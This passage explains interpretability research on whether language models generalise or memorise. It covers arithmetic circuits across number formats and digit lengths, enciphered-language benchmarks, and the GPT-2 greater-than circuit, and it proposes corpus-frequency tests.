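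Scoring also needs care, because many studies keep every output of each selected component, including connections that the search rejected. In the 1.4B model, scoring the shared connections this way raised their accuracy by 85 points. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that a common faithfulness measure gave the higher score to the circuit that did worse on new prompts in 13% to 24% of comparisons, depending on the method used to find the circuits. A frequency test should therefore keep only the selected connections and report the circuit's accuracy on new items in each band.

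### Following a circuit through training

Comparing checkpoints can help distinguish between explanations that look alike in a finished model. Suppose accuracy on common sums rises early, when ablating the circuit has no effect, and accuracy on rare sums rises only later, when ablation starts to reduce accuracy. The model probably stored common answers before it learned a procedure. If accuracy on both kinds of sum rises as the circuit forms, it is less likely that the model stored the common answers first.

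Researchers would need to find the circuit again at each checkpoint. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that Tigges and colleagues followed two circuits through 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training and found that the algorithms stayed stable while individual components changed. Ablating the final model's circuit components in an early checkpoint could therefore miss the components that implemented the algorithm at that point.

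### Sums in digits and words

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested whether models use the same circuit for sums in digits and in words. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in four formats. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

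To find the relevant neurons, they paired each problem with one that had the opposite signs, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They then estimated how far copying each neuron's activation from the first run into the second would shift the model towards its first answer:

score = (activation on 44 + 22 − activation on 44 − 22) × slope

The slope measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation shifts the model's preference between the two answers. The top 1% of MLP neurons formed the circuit. The researchers used the model's own answers, so the method also covers problems the model got wrong, which the circuit studies of GPT-J left out.

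On average, the circuits for digits and English words had an overlap of 0.145, meaning they shared about a quarter of their neurons. Two random sets of the same size would share about 1%. The overlap was 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (r = 0.75) and Spanish (r = 0.58), but the correlation for Italian was not significant.

The same pattern held for individual problems. Twelve of the 13 models relied significantly more on the digit circuit for English problems they solved than for those they got wrong. Models almost always failed when they hardly used that circuit, but using it didn't guarantee success. De Varda and colleagues confirmed the link by patching the neurons directly, with significant results in 32 of 38 combinations of model and format.

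In Llama 3.1 8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted correctness better than the digit circuit did. Uncertainty accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English and 20.4% in Spanish, compared with 11.0% and 5.3% for the circuit. The researchers don't know what algorithm the shared neurons carry out.

They did not count how often each format appears in a corpus. Sums in Italian words are presumably much rarer than sums in digits, so task frequency may explain the order of the scores. If so, the overlap suggests that the effect may arise because a model has a procedure for addition but often fails to use it when the format is rare. A first test would be to count the formats in the training text of OLMo 3, one of the 13 models.

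### Sums with numbers of different lengths

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compared circuits within a single format. Instead of sorting connections into a circuit and the rest, Sun gave every connection e an importance:

c(e) = average of (score without e − score of the full model)

If the connections rank in a similar order for two kinds of problem, the model is probably processing both in a similar way. Sun calls this consistency circuit stability.

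Sun tested Google's gemma-2-2b on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each, which gave 64 combinations of lengths. The circuits for these combinations fell into roughly five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number. The model was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

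Swapping the numbers in an addition problem helps control for frequency. For instance, 48,213,907 + 56 and 56 + 48,213,907 contain the same numbers and have the same answer, so neither term frequency nor output probability can explain a difference in how a model performs on them. People may write the longer number first more often, which would make the difference another effect of task frequency, but Sun did not count how often they do.

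A second experiment used true-or-false expressions. Adding brackets to an expression whose only operator is "not" doesn't change its value, but it lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-1.5 by 40%. The model's circuits also differed between the bracketed and unbracketed expressions.

These results link unstable circuits to poor generalisation but don't establish which causes which. Sun's measure also treats two circuits as different even if they carry out the same algorithm. Sun justifies this by arguing that a model with duplicate mechanisms should generalise less well. The copying experiments are a reason for caution, because circuits with little overlap worked almost equally well in them. Testing each circuit on the other kind of problem would show whether the difference matters.

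### Enciphered languages

When developers keep a training corpus secret, researchers can't count how often a test item occurs in it. They can instead rewrite the item in a newly invented code, so that the resulting text is very unlikely to occur in any corpus.

Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026) did this with whole languages in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*. They showed models sentences in an unnamed language with English translations, then asked about its grammar, such as whether numerals come before nouns. A model that recognises the language can answer from memory. Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could name 59% to 80% of 195 languages from only 16 sentence pairs.

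The researchers then replaced the letters in text from 127 languages that use the Latin alphabet. Gemma 4's accuracy in naming the languages fell from 64% to 0%, Qwen3.6's from 58% to less than 1%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 80% to between 3% and 4%.

The models relied on the examples in the prompt much more when the cipher kept them from recognising the language. Without the cipher, shuffling the translations in up to 128 pairs so they no longer matched the sentences changed Gemma 4's and Qwen3.6's accuracy on the grammar questions by at most 0.6 points. With the cipher, shuffling 128 pairs lowered Gemma 4's accuracy by 5.3 points and Qwen3.6's by 6.1.

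Even then, the models mostly applied the grammar of the translations to the unknown language. When Zhang and colleagues supplied translations in Japanese, which puts the verb last, Gemma 4 wrongly classified 74% of the languages with other word orders as verb-final. Without translations, it made this mistake for 15% of them. Enciphering the words had removed their surface frequency, but the model could still fall back on familiar grammatical patterns.

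*Rashid* tests whether material in the prompt can make up for a lack of prior exposure. The researchers enciphered ten languages and checked that models couldn't undo the cipher even with step-by-step instructions. A dictionary, solved examples and grammar notes helped GPT-5.1 translate the enciphered text into English, but with all three, only 11.9% of its translations scored above the lowest mark.

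### What re-encoding breaks

A cipher can change other properties of a text besides its familiarity. In the grammar tests, the enciphered text had about 1.3 times as many tokens as the original. Ciphers can also disrupt regular sound patterns, such as vowel harmony in Turkish, where the vowels in an ending match those in the stem.

A weak cipher may also let a model identify the original language. When Zhang and colleagues only rearranged letters within each language's own alphabet, Qwen3.6 still named between 3 and 9 languages per run. It relied on accented letters, because 87% of the languages had a unique set of non-English characters. The final cipher replaced the accents too.

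Losing familiar tokens would be more serious for arithmetic. If a stands for 0, b for 1 and so on, 23 × 18 becomes cd × bi. GPT-J has a useful embedding for 23, but its tokens for "cd" are unrelated to that number. A circuit that starts from number embeddings would therefore fail unless the model first converted the letters to digits.

This makes success more informative than failure. If a model solved cd × bi and ablating its usual multiplication circuit ruined the answer, that would be strong evidence that the circuit is not tied to familiar strings. If the model failed, the cause might be the conversion from letters to digits, so the test should include a separate prompt to write "cd" in digits. If the model still did worse on 23 than on 24 after re-encoding, the cause would also be unclear. Products of 23 might be inherently harder, or the model might be converting the letters to digits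 and then having its usual trouble with 23.

### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next number should be above 32. The paper identifies a circuit of seven attention heads and the last four MLPs. The heads copy the last two digits of the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs raise the probability of later years.

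They measured performance by

probability difference = P(years after the start year) − P(all other years)

where each year is a two-digit ending. The full model scored 81.7%. When the rest of the model received a prompt whose start year ended in 01, the circuit still scored 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When the researchers did the reverse and gave only the circuit the altered prompt, the score fell to −36.6%.

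The start years came from the 1100s to the 1700s, with endings from 02 to 98. The researchers excluded years that GPT-2 represents as one token, which include multiples of 100 and years in the 20th century. The excluded years are among the most common in text, so the evidence covers only less common ones.

The circuit also worked for price ranges, and GPT-2 used it even where it gave the wrong answer. When a sentence gave the year something ended and left the start year to be filled in, the model still predicted a later year. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism is somewhere between memorisation and generalisation. They could not rule out that the MLPs work as a lookup table of which years come after each start year.

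Corpus counts could narrow this down, though this test is only a proposal. OpenAI did not release GPT-2's training text, but OpenWebText is a public attempt to recreate it. Researchers could count how often each start year, each two-digit ending, and each pair of start and end years occurs in OpenWebText.

The simplest comparison keeps the last two digits and changes the century. The years 1132 and 1732 have the same correct endings, from 33 to 99, but 1132 is probably much rarer. The last two digits must stay fixed because they change the score even for a model that ignores the start year. If such a model gave all 100 endings equal probability, it would score 78% for a start year ending in 10 and −82% for one ending in 90.

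Changing the century would not expose a table that stores only the last two digits. To look for one, researchers could test whether GPT-2 favours pairs of endings that occur together in the corpus. There are 4,753 possible pairs with a start from 02 to 98 and a later ending. For a start year ending in s and an end year ending in y, they could fit

log P(y | s) = b₀ + b₁ log(count of y) + b₂ log(count of s and y as a range) + d(y − s)

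where d is a separate adjustment for each length of time. The adjustment is necessary because GPT-2's probabilities fall about 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because wars and similar events seldom last longer. A positive b₂ would suggest that the model stored particular pairs. If b₂ were close to zero, the model could still have one stored entry for each start year that promotes all later years. Testing for that would require training a model without some start years, much as Zeng and colleagues left out digits.

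The last step is to repeat the ablation by Hanna and colleagues separately for common and rare start years. If the circuit kept about 89% of the original score in both groups, the claim would hold across the years tested. If it kept 95% for the 1700s but only 50% for the 1100s, the circuit would explain much less of what GPT-2 does with rare years. Repeating the test across checkpoints would probably mean switching to a model such as Pythia and finding its circuit first, because Pythia's tokenizer may split years differently from GPT-2's.
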